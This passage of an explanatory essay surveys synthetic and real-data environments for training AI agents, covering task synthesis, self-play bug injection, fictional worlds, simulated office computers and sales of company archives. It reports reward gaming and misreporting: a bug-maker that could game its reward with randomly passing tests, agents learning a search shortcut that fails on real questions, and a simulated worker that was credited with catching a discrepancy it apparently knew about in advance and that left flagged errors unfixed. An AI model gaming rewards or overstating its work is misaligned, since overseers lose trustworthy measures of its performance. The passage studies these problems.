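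The gains also shrank as tasks got harder. On BFCLv3, the 8B model gained 26.7 points on the tasks that need the fewest tool calls, 15.3 on the middle group and 1.1 on the hardest. On τ²-bench, the corresponding gains were 9.3, 6.2 and 4.5 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that performance on hard tasks depends on the model's underlying ability. The short training tasks may also have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a median of six steps when it attempted them, and training capped each attempt at 20 turns.

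The 4B model did better with more training environments, up to the largest number tried. Training on 10 made it much worse than before, training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. But adding environments does not fill a gap that they all share. None of the tasks calls for a refusal, and the reward penalises any reply that isn't a properly formatted tool call. After training, the 8B model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on the part of BFCLv3 that tests whether a model holds back when no suitable tool exists. An agent trained this way has had no practice in refusing requests like the traveller's demand to cancel a non-cancellable ticket.

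### DeepSeek's synthesised tasks

Wang and colleagues worked with small models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek used the same kind of environment to train one of the strongest open models of late 2025. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), lists the agent tasks used in the RL stage.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Live web search | Synthetic |
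| Coding | 24,667 | Real repositories | Taken from the internet |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real notebook software | Taken from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

Only the general tasks, about 5% of the total, are entirely synthetic. But none of the instructions came from recordings of DeepSeek's users, even in tasks with real environments.

To make a general task, an agent begins with a category such as travel planning. It collects data from the internet or invents some, stores it in a database and writes tools for querying it. It then proposes a simple task and writes two programs, one that solves the task using the tools and one that checks the solution. Then it makes the task harder in rounds, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.

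In one example, the agent must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must come to less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must have at least four stars, and the afternoon attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a valid plan means searching many combinations, but a short program can check one. The task is hard but not messy, because the traveller has stated every preference in advance.

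This gap between solving and checking matters for the distillation objection to Simia, whose training traces came from stronger models. DeepSeek tested the model that wrote the general tasks on a sample of 50 of them. It solved 12% on the first attempt, while GPT-5 solved 62%. A model can therefore write tasks that it usually fails, and an agent trained on them by RL is not limited to copying what that model can do. DeepSeek kept only tasks that the model in training solved at least once in 100 attempts, so every task was difficult but within reach.

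DeepSeek then tested whether the practice transfers to unfamiliar tools. It took a version of the model that had been through SFT and ran RL on the general tasks alone, with extended reasoning switched off. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports substantial improvements on τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, another test of tool use, none of whose environments or tools appeared in the RL training. In the comparison model, the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, RL had covered only search and coding and brought no improvement on the three benchmarks.

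Practice on a few thousand invented tasks transferred to new tools, but practice on tens of thousands of tasks in real software did not. Planning a trip with 15 unfamiliar functions is closer to these benchmarks than fixing a bug is, so the invented tasks probably helped because they covered something the search and coding tasks lacked, not because of how realistic they were. The two models also came from different training runs, which makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to the invented tasks. Still, the result is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that agents need real experience, at least for tasks with a checkable answer.

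### Bugs that an agent makes for itself

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had the agent invent its own tasks in real software repositories. Each repository was a sealed copy with everything the program needs to run already installed. The agent received no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests.

One model both makes and repairs bugs. As the bug-maker, it works out how to run the project's tests and damages the code so that some of them fail. It then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As the repairer, it receives the damaged code and a description, written as code, of the missing tests, and must make all the tests pass again. An automatic check rejects careless bugs. For instance, restoring any one of the files that the bug-maker changed must make at least one failing test pass.

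The repairer earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The bug-maker's reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − 1.8s, for 0 < s < 1.

If one of eight repair attempts succeeds, the bug-maker receives a reward of 0.775, and if four succeed it receives 0.1. It receives −0.8 if every attempt or no attempt fixes the bug, and −1 if the bug fails the automatic check. The bug-maker therefore does best with bugs that the repairer fixes about a fifth of the time. Failed repairs also become new bugs for later attempts, imitating how programmers break things while trying to fix them.

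The researchers began with a 32B coding model from Meta that had not yet been through RL. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same repositories on issues that people had written or edited, with tests supplied. The self-play agent scored higher than this second agent on both benchmarks throughout training. Both benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary English, but the self-play agent's training tasks did not.

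This is close to the swap test described earlier, since only the source of the tasks changed and the environment stayed the same. The agent didn't need human-written issues, at least over 150 training steps. Part of the advantage of self-made bugs is probably that they change as the agent improves, unlike a fixed collection of issues. When Wei and colleagues trained a repairer only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, it also did worse than full self-play.

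The system still relies on human work. The bug-maker can use only test files that already exist in the repository, so tests that programmers wrote still define what counts as correct. Project history also helped. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the agent made trivial one-line changes and learned the least. It learned more from deleting whole chunks of code, and most from a mix of such deletions and bugs that undid real changes from the project's past, since those changes had often fixed someone's mistake.

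### Fictional worlds made by rules

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) builds its environment without real data or a language model. A program creates a fictional world of 1,000 people in 100 family trees and gives them friends, jobs, hobbies and dates of birth. It writes a short encyclopedia article about each person from a template. Grammar rules then produce questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" A question can have up to seven of these links, or hops. Because the program has the full set of relationships, it can compute the right answers exactly, and each new question takes almost no effort to produce.

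The agent sees only the question and has up to ten turns to search the articles, which come back three at a time, and combine what it finds. The reward is the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that it includes. The researchers trained four small models on about 55,000 questions and tested them on six sets of questions, five about real facts and one about invented ones.

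All four models improved on all six question sets. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, a set of two-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on FRAMES, whose questions need up to 15 hops. The agents searched fixed collections of articles, not the live web. When the researchers pooled all six collections into one, so that each search returned more irrelevant text, the model's average fell by only 1.9 points. It also did about as well in a new fictional world as in the one it had trained on, so it had not just memorised the family trees. The Qwen models learned to search more often when a question had more hops, but Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, did not.

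To compare with real data, Kabra and colleagues trained the same models on 55,000 questions that people had written about the 2018 version of Wikipedia. The table gives the F1 scores from one training run of each kind, with standard errors of about two points or less.

| Benchmark | Source of facts | 3B, fictional training | 3B, real training | 7B, fictional training | 7B, real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
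| HotpotQA | Wikipedia, 2018 | 61.5 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Wikipedia, 2018 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia, 2018 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia, 2023 | 27.6 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 30.7 |
| SynthWorlds-RM | Wikidata, 2025 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds-SM | Invented | 34.8 | 25.1 | 41.8 | 33.8 |

Training on real data gave higher scores on the three older benchmarks, which draw on the same Wikipedia as the real training questions. Kabra and colleagues write that this advantage narrows on the three newer benchmarks for every model and disappears for the two Qwen models in the table. That is true on average, but the average includes SynthWorlds-SM, whose facts are also fictional. On the newer benchmarks with real facts, training on fictional data gave clearly higher scores on FRAMES and slightly lower scores on SynthWorlds-RM.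 Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini still scored higher with real data on the newer benchmarks overall, but by a smaller margin.

The two SynthWorlds tests help explain the pattern. They ask the same questions about the same network of relationships, once with real names and once with invented ones, so any difference in score comes from what the model already knows about the real names. For Qwen2.5-3B, this difference was 8 points before training. It grew to 11 after training on real questions and disappeared after training on fictional ones. An agent that practises on real questions can sometimes skip the search because it remembers the answer, and RL rewards it for doing so. This habit helps more with old Wikipedia facts than with newer ones. Training on real questions probably made the model rely more on facts it already had rather than teaching it new ones, because the Qwen models' scores on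 a separate test of recall without searching barely changed after either kind of training.

Training on fictional material can also teach agents shortcuts. In one variant, the researchers added questions with constraints, such as a friend whose hobby is reading or a person born on a particular date. They expected the harder questions to help, but the agents got worse at real search. A rare detail like a date of birth identifies one article, so an agent could often find the right page at once by pasting the whole question into the search box, without breaking it into parts. The agents kept doing this in tests where it doesn't work.

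For example, one question asks which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The agent trained on constraints searched for the whole question, tried five slight rewordings and gave the wrong song. The agent trained on plain hops first found that the performer was Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him and answered "Hey Jude".

The verifier in this experiment rewarded only correct answers, but the agents still learned a harmful method because it worked in the environment. Better verifiers can't prevent this. Kabra and colleagues discovered the problem only by testing the agents on real questions.

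### The case for real anchors

Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, argue that a language model that invents environments mostly reproduces its own tendencies. They examined the tools in three well-known training datasets. ToolLLM uses real public services, while language models invented the tools in ToolACE and Nvidia's Nemotron dataset. In all three, at least three-quarters of the tools only look something up. Few change a record, as issuing a refund does, or process data into something new. In more than 90% of the traces, the longest chain of dependent tool calls had at most two links.

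ToolLLM has the same weakness, although its services are real. Public services that change records usually require an account, so ToolLLM collected ones that anyone can query. Its tools also allowed longer chains of dependent calls than its tasks used. Real tools are therefore not enough, and someone also has to design tasks that require combining them.

The team's own system, GAIS, starts with the source code of more than 1,000 real MCP servers, which are programs that connect models to outside tools. A language model rewrites each tool as a Python function that runs offline and must pass tests. A planner then builds tasks around actions that change records, and adds rules that sometimes require the agent to refuse. The resulting traces average 5.5 tool calls and 4.3 dependencies between calls, compared with averages of 1.7 to 2.8 calls and at most 0.31 dependencies in the other three datasets.

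Models that trained on this data beat those that trained on rival datasets on BFCL, τ²-bench and ACEBench, another test of tool use. They also kept improving with more data after the others had levelled off. Shi and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time and found that diverse environments and complex tasks were both essential. The real servers provide the diversity, but the complexity comes mainly from the planner, which could in principle also work with invented tools.

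The link to real tools is also weaker than it sounds. If a rewritten tool keeps failing its tests, the language model may simplify its internal logic as long as the inputs and outputs keep their original form. A tool simplified this way keeps little more than the real description. For example, a shop's refund tool might still require an order number and a payment method but no longer apply the rule about gift cards.

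Shi and colleagues call grounding "indispensable" for breaking the bias towards lookups, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Wang and colleagues reduced the same bias by filtering out scenarios that don't change any records. Their tasks average 8.5 steps and aren't based on real tools. Kabra and colleagues avoided a language model's habits altogether by building their worlds from rules, although these worlds contain only family, friends and a few attributes. Nobody has compared GAIS with Agent World Model directly.

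Wei and colleagues make a separate argument for using real code in training, based on the limits of what self-play can discover. They write that someone who could only experiment with Python would learn all its quirks but nothing of what programmers have built into real software. They also show how a bug-maker could exploit its reward. It could write a test that passes at random one time in five, which earns close to the maximum reward and teaches the repairer nothing. Or it could find one narrow kind of problem, such as multiplying ever longer numbers, and keep the difficulty just right indefinitely. Their remedy is to tie the bug-maker to large and varied collections of real code and to stop it from drifting far from its original instructions.

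The same authors doubt that self-play can improve how an agent communicates with people. Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A purely self-interested player accepts any positive amount, but people often reject offers they find insulting. An agent that practised only against itself could learn to play well and still misjudge people. This objection applies directly to messy work, where success depends partly on how other people react, though it is largely irrelevant to bugs with clear tests. Wei and colleagues did not test the objection, since all their tasks ended in code that either passed or failed.

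### Longer chains of steps

Most of these training tasks are short compared with a day's work. Agent World Model allowed 20 turns, and PhantomEnvironments allowed 10. The best evidence on longer tasks comes from search tasks, where the instructions are synthetic but the tools are often real.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding very hard-to-find facts on the web, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 51.4% when it had to stop at the limit of the text it can hold at once. When it could summarise its earlier work and continue, it averaged 364 steps and scored as much as 60.2%. It scored 67.6% when it discarded all its earlier tool results each time it neared the limit. If discarding those results helps, the steps probably depend on one another less than their number suggests, and a long search is closer to several fresh attempts at the same question. A month of bookkeeping is different, because the agent needs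 the early entries to balance the books.

*QUEST* (2026) presents open research agents trained only on synthetic tasks. The agents must find facts, write a report and cite their sources, which is closer to office work than searching for one answer. The largest has 35 billion parameters, and its developers report the best overall results among recent open-weight agents across eight benchmarks. Synthetic tasks are evidently enough to train competitive research agents, although people produced the sources these agents read.

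### What each system took from the real world

| System | Real input | What the developers or their models invented |
|---|---|---|
| PhantomEnvironments | None | People, articles and questions |
| Agent World Model | 100 domain names | Scenarios, records, tools and tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, general tasks | Some data from the internet | Tools, tasks and verifiers |
| GAIS | Descriptions and source code of real tools | Offline versions of the tools, tasks and users |
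| Self-play SWE-RL | Artefacts: repositories with their tests and history | Bugs |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, search tasks | Live responses from search tools | Most of the questions |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Live responses in the final stage of training | The simulation used for earlier trials |

The environments in the first six rows contain no recordings of people at work. DreamGym and Simia each needed thousands of recorded traces to simulate an environment, but an environment written as code can run without any. For tasks with a clear test of success, this weakens even the modest claim that building a simulator requires real traces. The developers mostly used public code and public text instead. Every agent in the table also began as a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, so the "None" in the first row applies only to the environment.

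Researchers also choose real inputs based on what is easy to get. Anyone can copy a public repository, read the source code of an MCP server or pay for a search service, but a company's records of refund disputes, including emails between the warehouse and the accounts department, are not public.

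## Office work: simulated computers and purchased company records

The finished files on a financial adviser's computer don't show how she made them, and they contain many of her clients' private details. To train an agent to do a month of her work, some developers simulate a computer and make up the clients and the month's work. Others buy the internal records of real companies, usually ones that have closed, or record their own staff at work.

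### A month of work on an invented computer

In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, Ge, Peng and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built 1,000 synthetic computers and had an agent do about a month of simulated work on each. Runs averaged 2,272 turns, while Agent World Model limited its agents to 20.

Each computer starts as a paragraph about a person, called a persona. One persona is a financial adviser who uses forecasts from the investment company Vanguard to divide clients' money between shares and bonds. A language model expands this into a profile of Margaret Forsythe of Denver, with an employer, two years of past projects, named colleagues and a habit of saving dated copies of her spreadsheets. It then plans her folders and files, including when each file appeared and which files derive from which. For example, Forsythe's workbook of projections copies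 figures from a Vanguard PDF, and her later portfolio models build on the workbook. The system creates the files in that order, so each can draw on earlier ones. It downloads public documents from the web where it can, and an agent writes the rest. The average computer has 112 files.

A setup agent studies the computer and decides what its owner should achieve. Forsythe gets five assignments for January 2026, including updating her firm's three model portfolios and preparing an investment plan for a new client, Robert Castellano, who has $7.2 million and wants a second home in Aspen. The setup agent also invents the people Forsythe has to deal with, an average of 5.5 per computer, and gives them files that she can get only by asking. It builds traps into some of these people and files. Castellano's account statements are inconsistent by 1.7 percentage points, and a junior colleague, Kevin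 Tran, keeps confusing percentages with basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

A second agent then works as Forsythe. It plans each week and works through one day per session, starting from the activity log, the current files and any replies. A whole run takes 8.59 hours and includes about 31 messages to and from other people. The agent averages roughly 110 turns a day over 20 working days. It has to get anything older than the current day from the files and the log, much as a person would.

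The simulation seems to leak information to the agent, though. The published plan for Forsythe's first week schedules her to raise the exact discrepancy in Castellano's statements on Tuesday and to correct three of Tran's mistakes on Thursday. The agent wrote this plan before the week began, and it isn't supposed to see other people's files until they share them. Perhaps it learned of the traps from the descriptions of colleagues it receives at the start. The final report still credits it with catching the discrepancy. The log also records an hour-long call with Castellano, but the simulated people reply to messages between sessions, so the agent may have written both sides of the call.

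Even so, the runs produce mistakes that a ten-step refund could not. Forsythe's month scored 71.5%, and most of the lost marks came from documents that contradicted each other. Large American companies made up 14% of the cautious portfolio in the spreadsheet, 20% in the slides and 27.4% in the final PDF. A memo to the firm's advisers described an increase in clients' emerging-market holdings, but the investment committee had voted to cut them. On day 17 a colleague listed errors in a workbook and told Forsythe not to submit it as it stood. On day 19 the agent sent her a blank message, one of ten in the final week, and it never fixed the errors.

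### What the agent learns from the runs

Ge and colleagues used these traces to write advice for agents, not to train a model. A language model wrote a report on what had gone well and badly on each of 900 computers, and the system extracted lessons from each report. It then grouped the lessons by occupation, merged similar ones, counted how often each came up and wrote an advice sheet, or "skill", for each occupation. The sheet for financial analysts includes instructions to keep a single authoritative source for every shared figure and never to reuse a version number.

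The same agent then worked on the other 100 computers, with and without the sheets. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the finished documents against a detailed marking scheme. The average score was 61.6% without the sheets and 68.6% with them, and the agent did better with its sheet on 83 of the 100 computers. Sheets based on 100 computers improved the score on 64% of the test computers, and sheets based on 500 improved it on 75%. Sheets based on only ten brought no improvement, probably because most occupations had no sheet of their own.

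Written reports can also point to a specific moment in a long task, such as the blank message on day 19 of Forsythe's month. RL would have difficulty doing this, because eight attempts at the month would take about 69 hours of agent time and produce eight scores, and the formula given earlier would spread each score evenly over about 2,272 turns.

But the agent without a sheet had no advice at all, so the comparison doesn't show whether the 900 simulated months helped more than any sensible checklist would have. The model could have written the rules about shared figures and version numbers without running any simulations. The runs probably added a ranking of which familiar advice this model kept ignoring, which is useful but isn't new knowledge about finance.

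Claude models also filled nearly every role. They set the objectives, played Forsythe, wrote the marking schemes and judged the results. If Claude has a mistaken idea of what an investment committee wants, the mistake will appear in all four roles and the scores won't reveal it.

The test outside the simulation is therefore more informative. GDPval is OpenAI's set of 220 tasks based on professional work, each with its own official marking scheme. Sonnet, the Claude model that had done the simulated work, did better with the sheets on 105 tasks and worse on 67, and the other 48 were presumably ties. If the sheets made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. The larger Opus and smaller Haiku models also improved, but by less. However, Claude was again the judge, and the agent took an average of 31 turns and 17 minutes per task. Lessons from simulated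 months thus carried over to short, fairly realistic tasks, but nobody has tested whether they carry over to a month of real work.

Ge and colleagues argue that the method could scale to millions or even billions of computers, because personas are so plentiful. That would provide quantity, but coverage is harder because every computer would contain what a language model expects it to contain. They concede that their file systems are too clean, without the abandoned drafts, duplicates and stray downloads of a real one. They also write that their simulated colleagues mostly react, whereas real ones have deadlines and meetings of their own, which are a large part of the mess in an office.

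### Companies that exist only for training

Commercial developers put more human work into their simulations. Turing, a company that sells training data and environments, invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep as a place for agents to practise, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which summarises a report in *The Atlantic*. Cirrus Sleep's imaginary employees have salaries and personal lives, and they rarely take time off. Simulated workplaces of this type include accounts, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes and gossip. Turing describes its environments as working replicas of programs such as Salesforce and Zendesk, with company policies written by experts and software that records every trace. These simulations are at the second level of the earlier scale of realism, like Silva's shop, but agents have far more documents to sort through.

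The industry also hires former lawyers, bankers and consultants to recreate cases from their fields. One is a wrongful-death suit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents, including a death certificate and the facility's internal correspondence. These professionals draw on their memories of real work. A lawyer who has handled similar suits knows details of the paperwork that a language model might not guess, though people probably remember old cases as tidier than they were.

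Halluminate, a nine-person company in San Francisco, bases its tasks more closely on real events. Inc. Russia reports that in August 2026 the company published a test with 88 tasks modelled on real private-equity deals, using anonymised data. People who work on such deals wrote and checked the tasks. In one, the agent has to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings, while the terms of the deal keep changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51%. Agents left out necessary edits, used the wrong method or relied on outdated figures.

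Forsythe's agent also left outdated figures in its documents while working on a computer that Claude had made up. This is some evidence that invented offices can reproduce a difficulty found in real ones, at least when the difficulty lies in how the agent keeps its own records. It is weaker evidence that they can reproduce difficulties that come from other people.

### The trade in company records

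The alternative is to buy the documents. SimpleClosure, which helps failed start-ups shut down, now also sells their records, including source code, emails and Slack messages. Citing *Forbes*, Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that SimpleClosure arranged nearly 100 such sales in a year and that the companies received between $10,000 and $100,000 each. SimpleClosure removes personal details before it licenses the data.

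*WIRED* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI, working with the data supplier Handshake AI, was instead asking individual contractors to upload real work from past and present jobs. It wanted the actual documents or spreadsheets, not summaries. The contractors had to remove confidential material themselves, though an employer might disagree with them about what was confidential. OpenAI wanted the files to compare agents with people on real tasks, which is evaluation rather than training.

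The largest known sale of this kind involves Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the auction for its internal data in August with a bid of $10 million. According to court findings reported in IBTimes UK's *Over 120 US Lawmakers Urge Google*, the archive holds about 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, 100 million emails and 30 million lines of the airline's own code, which makes the price less than two cents a message. Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026) gives larger counts from the travel publication *Skift*: 1.9 billion emails from 91,000 accounts and 664 million Teams items.

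The original terms protected passengers better than staff. The flight attendants' union objected that the agreement "nowhere requires that anyone screen for" confidential employee information, in a court filing quoted in Scripps News' *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*. On 8 October, 121 members of Congress, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Steven Horsford, wrote to both companies. They asked for the sale to exclude employee data as far as possible, and for an independent review of staff confidentiality before any transfer. They also warned that a dataset without names can still identify people.

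Google then accepted tighter terms. The sale now excludes medical records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary and safety records, and identity documents. An outside company, Tonic AI, must remove anything that identifies a person, and an independent assessor will check the result. Google may not try to identify anyone in the data. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*.

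### Meta's recordings of its own staff

Emails and files show little of what people do at the keyboard. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

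Meta's reason for making the recordings was narrower than that vision. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, the company said its models were already good at coding and research but struggled with simple actions such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. These actions take a few seconds, so Meta's project is weak evidence that agents need real recordings to learn long, messy work.

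Meta employees could not opt out of the recording at first, and they worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. More than 1,500 signed a petition against it. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that in June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption.

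Meta suspended the project soon afterwards while it investigated a security failure. On 18 June it discovered that the recordings were open to people who should not have had access, and a patch issued within four hours did not fix the problem. On 22 June an engineer warned colleagues that anyone at the company could reach the data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the exposed material covered 45,000 database tables and included private conversations and performance information. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had misused the data.

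In September the project was still suspended, and Meta said that participation would be optional if it resumed. The project's value remains unclear. In July, a manager said that Meta had not used the recordings to train its latest models, while Bosworth said that the recordings had been more useful than expected. Both could be true, since a company can learn something from recordings without training a model on them.

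### From an archive to an environment

Google has said it will use Spirit's data for product development and AI training, but it has not said how. One likely use is to build environments at the third level of realism, where the starting files are real and the agent's attempts are simulated. Jacobs describes a market where developers use company archives to build "reinforcement learning gyms", and Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises environments "built with real enterprise data".

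Suppose a bug in Spirit's crew-scheduling program sent two pilots to the wrong airport. The archive might contain a complaint to the IT department, a dozen emails about it and the corrected code. To turn these records into an environment, a developer first has to replace the real names. HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI* explains that the cleaning must preserve the links between particular emails, IT tickets and code revisions. Each pilot therefore needs the same false name everywhere. The developer then restores the code and mailboxes to the morning of the complaint, hides everything that came later and builds working copies of the email and ticket programs. Finally, the developer writes a verifier, perhaps a test that the original code fails and the corrected code passes.

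The archive supplies much of this, but not a usable trace. Like a code repository, it leaves out the theories the engineer dropped and what she heard when she phoned the crew desk. The outcome is also uncertain, because someone can close a ticket without fixing the problem. If the agent emails a dispatcher a question that nobody asked at the time, a language model has to make up the reply. The environment then has all the weaknesses of simulated people, even though its files are real.

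Records can also be out of date. O'Connor retells a story from Anthropic in *هل نريد حقاً أن تقف الآلات وراء ظهورنا في العمل؟*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column. AI agents kept sending one employee requests for T-shirts and mugs because his name appeared in a months-old document about company merchandise, though his job had since changed. Anthropic now encourages staff to work in recorded meetings and open channels, because agents can't learn from conversations that leave no record.

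Some companies separately sell the reasoning missing from company records. CIOL's *Scaler Cofounder Anshuman Singh Launches AI Startup Arcfront* (2026) describes Arcfront, which works with organisations and experts to reconstruct how a professional reached a decision. For a system failure, that includes what the engineer investigated, what she ruled out and why she chose a particular fix. Arcfront says it has built more than 1,000 environments and that four of the five leading AI laboratories are customers, but it doesn't name them. These reconstructions depend on how well people remember and explain their own thinking.

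The sources available to a developer therefore have different gaps:

| Source | Actions | Reasons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of emails and files | Only those that left a message or a saved version | Where someone wrote them down | Sometimes, often scattered |
| Keystroke and screen recording | Nearly all, on that computer | Not recorded | Seldom |
| Expert reconstruction | As people remember them | As people remember them | Usually |
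| Month on a simulated computer | All | In the agent's plans and logs | A language model's score |

The simulated month is the only complete row, which helps to explain its appeal, but everything in that row comes from a model.

Most purchased archives come from companies that failed. Spirit Airlines, for example, went bankrupt twice in two years. Its engineers may still have handled their tickets well, and an agent in an RL environment doesn't have to copy what they did. Supervised fine-tuning on the airline's planning documents would make less sense, because it would train the model to imitate them.

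### What the spending shows

The fact that AI companies pay for real workplace records doesn't prove that they need them. Mercor (2025), which supplies training data to AI developers, wrote that there is a sim-to-real gap between academic benchmarks and the results that customers care about. It later bid $7.5 million for Spirit's archive. SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, told *Forbes* of "a gold rush" for real-world data. Both companies may be right, but they earn more if buyers believe they need such data, so their statements add little to the evidence.

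The purchases are harder to dismiss, because Google and other buyers spend their own money. But $10 million is a small sum for a company of Google's size, and it could reasonably bid that much even if its staff believed the data would probably be useless. If they thought there was a 5% chance that the archive would save $300 million of other work, the expected saving would be $15 million, which is more than the bid. An auction price also depends on what the second-highest bidder will pay, so it doesn't show how much more Google would have offered.

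ConsumerAffairs' *Why is Google buying defunct Spirit Airlines' internal data?* quotes a Google spokesperson's modest explanation that the data "can be helpful in improving our products and AI models". Meta's behaviour suggests that a company may collect such data before it knows whether the data is worth having. Meta had been recording its staff for about two months when it suspended the recordings. Stephane Kasriel, one of its vice presidents, said at the time that it had enough data "to assess the long-term value of the tool", according to The Indian Express' *Meta halts AI training project tracking employees after internal security lapse*.

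A developer may also want real data for reasons other than training in bulk. OpenAI asked for past work to evaluate agents, and a few hundred good cases can be enough for that. Real data can save time too. Turing can invent a pillow company's emails, but someone must check that the salaries in one document match the budget in another, while a real archive is already largely consistent. These reasons require only the weaker versions of the claim about real experience, in which real data helps to check a simulator or saves time.

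The reported sums for simulation are also larger. Jacobs writes that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on training environments. Halluminate says that its revenue has passed $50 million a year. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato, a start-up that simulates jobs for agents, raised $16 million in a single funding round. Google paid less than that for an airline's records. Scale AI said in February that nearly half of its new training-data projects involved RL environments. Mercor pursued both records and simulation. It lost the auction, but over the summer it had agreed to buy Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces.

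The argument from spending also implies that developers need simulation even more than they need records, but the figures don't separate the two cleanly because some simulations contain purchased records. Repeat purchases would be better evidence. If a laboratory trained on one company's email and then paid more for the next company's, it had presumably found something in the first set that its simulators could not supply.

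### Consent as a limit on supply

The people in the records may not want them sold. Spirit's employees knew that the airline could read their messages, but they had no reason to expect that another company would train AI on them. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told *Forbes* that Slack messages are not generic data: "It's identifiable people." Even without names, a long email thread can reveal who wrote it through a job, a route and a date.

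Thorough cleaning makes the data less useful. Infobae reports that Google may withdraw from the Spirit contract if cleaning reduces the volume of data by more than 8%. The content removed may matter more than the volume. The revised sale leaves out disciplinary files and, according to *Skift*, payroll and union grievances. An agent trained on the remainder could see thousands of routine requests for aircraft parts but nothing about how the airline handled a dispute with a mechanic. The exclusions reduce the quantity of data only slightly but its coverage considerably, and they remove records of some of the messiest work.

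Future sales may be harder to arrange. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, says the union will seek data-protection clauses in its contracts with other airlines and has begun talking to state politicians about new laws. Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, called the Spirit settlement a fairly good result for employees but said a simpler rule would be to ban such sales. Without the union, it isn't obvious who would have objected. Employees of a failed start-up with 30 staff and no union have much less bargaining power.

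Recording work can also change it. Jason Ambrosi, who leads the largest American pilots' union, warned that airline safety reporting depends on trust that reports will stay secret, and that people stop reporting when they lose that trust. O'Connor makes a similar point about offices where agents can see everything, citing Ethan Bernstein's finding that too much transparency makes workers hold back and experiment less. She expects private conversations to continue out of the agents' sight, making the agents' picture of the organisation less and less accurate.

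## Simulated customers compared with 451 people

Language models played both Forsythe's colleagues and Silva, because code can't play an annoyed customer. The developers of the coding agent Cursor consider users harder to simulate than computers. The most direct measurement of what simulated users leave out comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), in which Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people take the simulator's place.

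### The same agent with human customers

The researchers used the original τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They kept the agent (GPT-5.2), tools, databases and verifier the same and changed only who played the customer. The participants were American adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each one read a customer's instructions beside a chat window, typed that customer's messages, stopped when the matter seemed settled and filled in a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations.

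For comparison, 31 language models played the same customers. Four were specialised models trained to imitate users or to write like people.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues measured four kinds of behaviour: communication style, the amount and timing of information, clarification (including how often customers sound unsure), and reactions to errors. Each kind covers several counts, such as the percentage of messages with polite wording. For each count, a Sørensen–Dice coefficient compares the simulator's average, M, with the human average, H:

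Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

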